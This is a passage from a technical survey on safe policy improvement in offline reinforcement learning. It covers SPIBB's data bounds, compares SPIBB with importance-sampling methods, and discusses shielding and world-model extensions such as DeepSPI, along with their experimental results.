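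*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened the bound. The factor 2^S allows for actions that could lead to any of the S states. The paper replaces each such transition with a chain of yes-or-no steps, where the process either moves to the first state or goes on to a similar step for the second, and so on. This leaves every policy's return unchanged, and the chain appears only in the proof, so SPIBB itself stays the same. The term 2 · S · A · 2^S becomes 8 · S² · A², so the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

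With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, a slack of 0.1 then requires about 21 million visits per state-action pair instead of 100 million, leaving out the predicted gain. The formulas from Wienhöft and colleagues give a reduction by a factor of about five, although the researchers describe it as a factor of ten for a problem of about this size. A second method, based on the beta distribution, reduces the count further, but it still exceeds 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

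In the gridworld, SPIBB's policy began to improve with about half as much data when it used the lower thresholds that give the same slack under the new bounds. That slack was still far too large to rule out a loss, so the result supports lower thresholds as a practical choice but does not make the guarantee useful.

Knowledge of the environment can save much more data. In a battery-trading problem, Petrik and colleagues treated the physics of the battery as known, so they estimated only how prices move among 10 levels rather than transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) similarly uses known relationships between transition probabilities, and also removes actions that cannot be needed. It reports needing several orders of magnitude less data for the same guarantees.

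### Comparison with importance sampling

| | HCPI with importance sampling | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| States | May be infinite or partly hidden | Must be finite and fully observed |
| Horizon | Data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps | Data needed grows with a power of 1/(1 − γ) |
| Old policy | Needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities to compute weights | Needs the baseline's action probabilities to copy them |
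| Slack | None below the chosen floor | Allows a loss of up to ζ |

Laroche and colleagues criticise importance sampling because it has high variance and fails on long horizons, citing Guo, Thomas and Brunskill. They point out that SPIBB's slack, by contrast, grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which they treat as the effective horizon.

This comparison holds V_max fixed, as in a task with a single reward at the end. Even with V_max fixed, the number of visits needed for a given slack grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100. If rewards accumulate, V_max also grows tenfold, and the number of visits grows by a factor of 10,000. This is still far slower than exponential growth over long horizons, but the starting figure is in the millions.

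Laroche and colleagues grant that importance sampling doesn't depend on a model and can give guarantees for infinitely many states. SPIBB, by contrast, needs states that recur. In a process where every history leads to a new state, few state-action pairs beyond the first steps would reach the threshold. SPIBB would then copy the baseline almost everywhere, which is safe but improves little on it.

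Hidden states are more dangerous. In the earlier clinic example, doctors treated half of the mildly ill patients and all of the critical ones. If the records include severity, SPIBB's policy keeps treating every critical patient, because the data contain no untreated ones. Without severity, all patients appear to be in the same state, and the 450 untreated patients all survived, so SPIBB's policy could stop treatment for everyone. Importance sampling would also go wrong here, because the doctors' choices depended on severity. It can handle hidden states only if the log contains the right action probabilities.

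The same problem can arise in games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses SPIBB's fallback to train a player against a mix of opponents' strategies. If each opponent draws one strategy at the start of a game and plays it throughout, that choice is a hidden part of the state.

Both methods need the old policy's probabilities, but they can use estimates. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) adapts SPIBB to a baseline estimated from how often each action occurred in each state in the log.

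The difference in slack matters most to a user who cannot accept any loss. Such a user could reject any SPIBB policy with a positive ζ, but at realistic thresholds they would then reject nearly all of them.

### SPIBB in simulations

Laroche and colleagues repeated their gridworld experiment 100,000 times for each setting, with a new log each time. The agent moved in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. To measure safety, they averaged the returns of the worst 1% of the learned policies.

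Planning with the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but it often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log might contain only one or two examples. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight failures with low thresholds and only 10 trajectories. A policy built purely for the worst case did even worse than planning with the estimated model. It kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never took it to the goal.

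HCPI was nearly safe but improved less than SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues ran it with Student's t-test at δ = 0.9, or only 10% confidence, because this gave the best compromise between safety and average return. They also used the test data to pick the best of 11 mixtures, whereas the original method tests a single candidate. The comparison therefore shows which method worked better after tuning, but not how HCPI would perform at the usual 95% confidence.

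On randomly generated processes with a poor baseline, ordinary planning was better than SPIBB and safe enough, while SPIBB was too cautious with small logs. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods kept their worst 1% of policies safe.

Laroche and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. Exact states hardly ever recur there, so they counted nearby states as partial visits. Over 300 runs per setting, this version beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The same learning algorithm without the fallback did much worse than the baseline. These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover approximate counts.

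### Adding a shield

SPIBB assumes that the baseline is safe to copy. In the machine example, copying it means continuing to risk a breakdown on 1% of nights. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) removes such actions with a shield, a rule that blocks actions likely to lead to states the user has marked as unsafe.

The algorithm computes a confidence interval for every transition probability and assumes the worst values within these intervals. The shield allows an action if the chance of breaking the safety requirement is below a limit θ when the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The algorithm removes blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. It then runs SPIBB from this shielded baseline. The log contains only two fast nights, so in the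 worst case the machine would almost certainly break down. The shield would therefore block fast nights, and SPIBB would find the best policy.

Using the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. More importantly, θ limits only the risk from each state onwards, not the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and that a safe alternative is available. At θ = 0.2 the shield allows the action every time, even though a policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster.

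The improvement guarantee is also relative to the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original policy if the shield blocks a high-reward action that carries a small risk.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on each of four problems, with thresholds of only 3 or 7 visits. Shielding generally helped most with small logs and in the worst 1% of runs. On a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. With larger logs, shielded and unshielded runs usually had similar returns.

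### Learned world models

Counting visits is impractical when the state is an image, because almost every image is new. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) instead learn a world model, a neural network that compresses each state and predicts rewards and transitions between the compressed states. Rather than require enough visits to every state-action pair, they limit the model's average error over the states that the current policy visits.

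Such an average says little about places that the current policy rarely goes, and a policy that goes there more often could exploit the model's mistakes. Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit the ratio of new to old action probabilities in every state. If the largest ratio is ρ and the compression stays fixed during the update, the true gain is at least the gain predicted by the world model minus

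L · (reward error / γ + K · transition error) · [1 / (1/ρ − γ) + 1 / (1 − γ)]

L is the average episode length, and K depends on how sharply values can change between similar compressed states. The ratio must stay below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99, whereas PPO commonly clips at 1.2. Even with a ratio of 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps, no transition error and an average reward error of 0.001, the slack is about 300, while the largest possible return is 100 if no reward exceeds 1.

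The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, relies on PPO's clipping instead of enforcing this limit. It subtracts the world model's errors from the estimated advantages, so that clipping also restrains changes to the compression. Because clipping does not strictly limit the ratios, the theorem does not guarantee that each update in the experiments improved the policy.

The results still suggest that the world model helps. In a small maze, two similar-looking cells required different actions, but the agent rarely reached one of them. PPO's network treated the two cells as the same state, and its return was about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to distinguish them and reached about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and than a version of PPO that learned a world model without restraining its effect on the policy. A variant that trained its policy entirely on trajectories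 generated by the world model learned useful behaviour in several games, but its median score was below PPO's.
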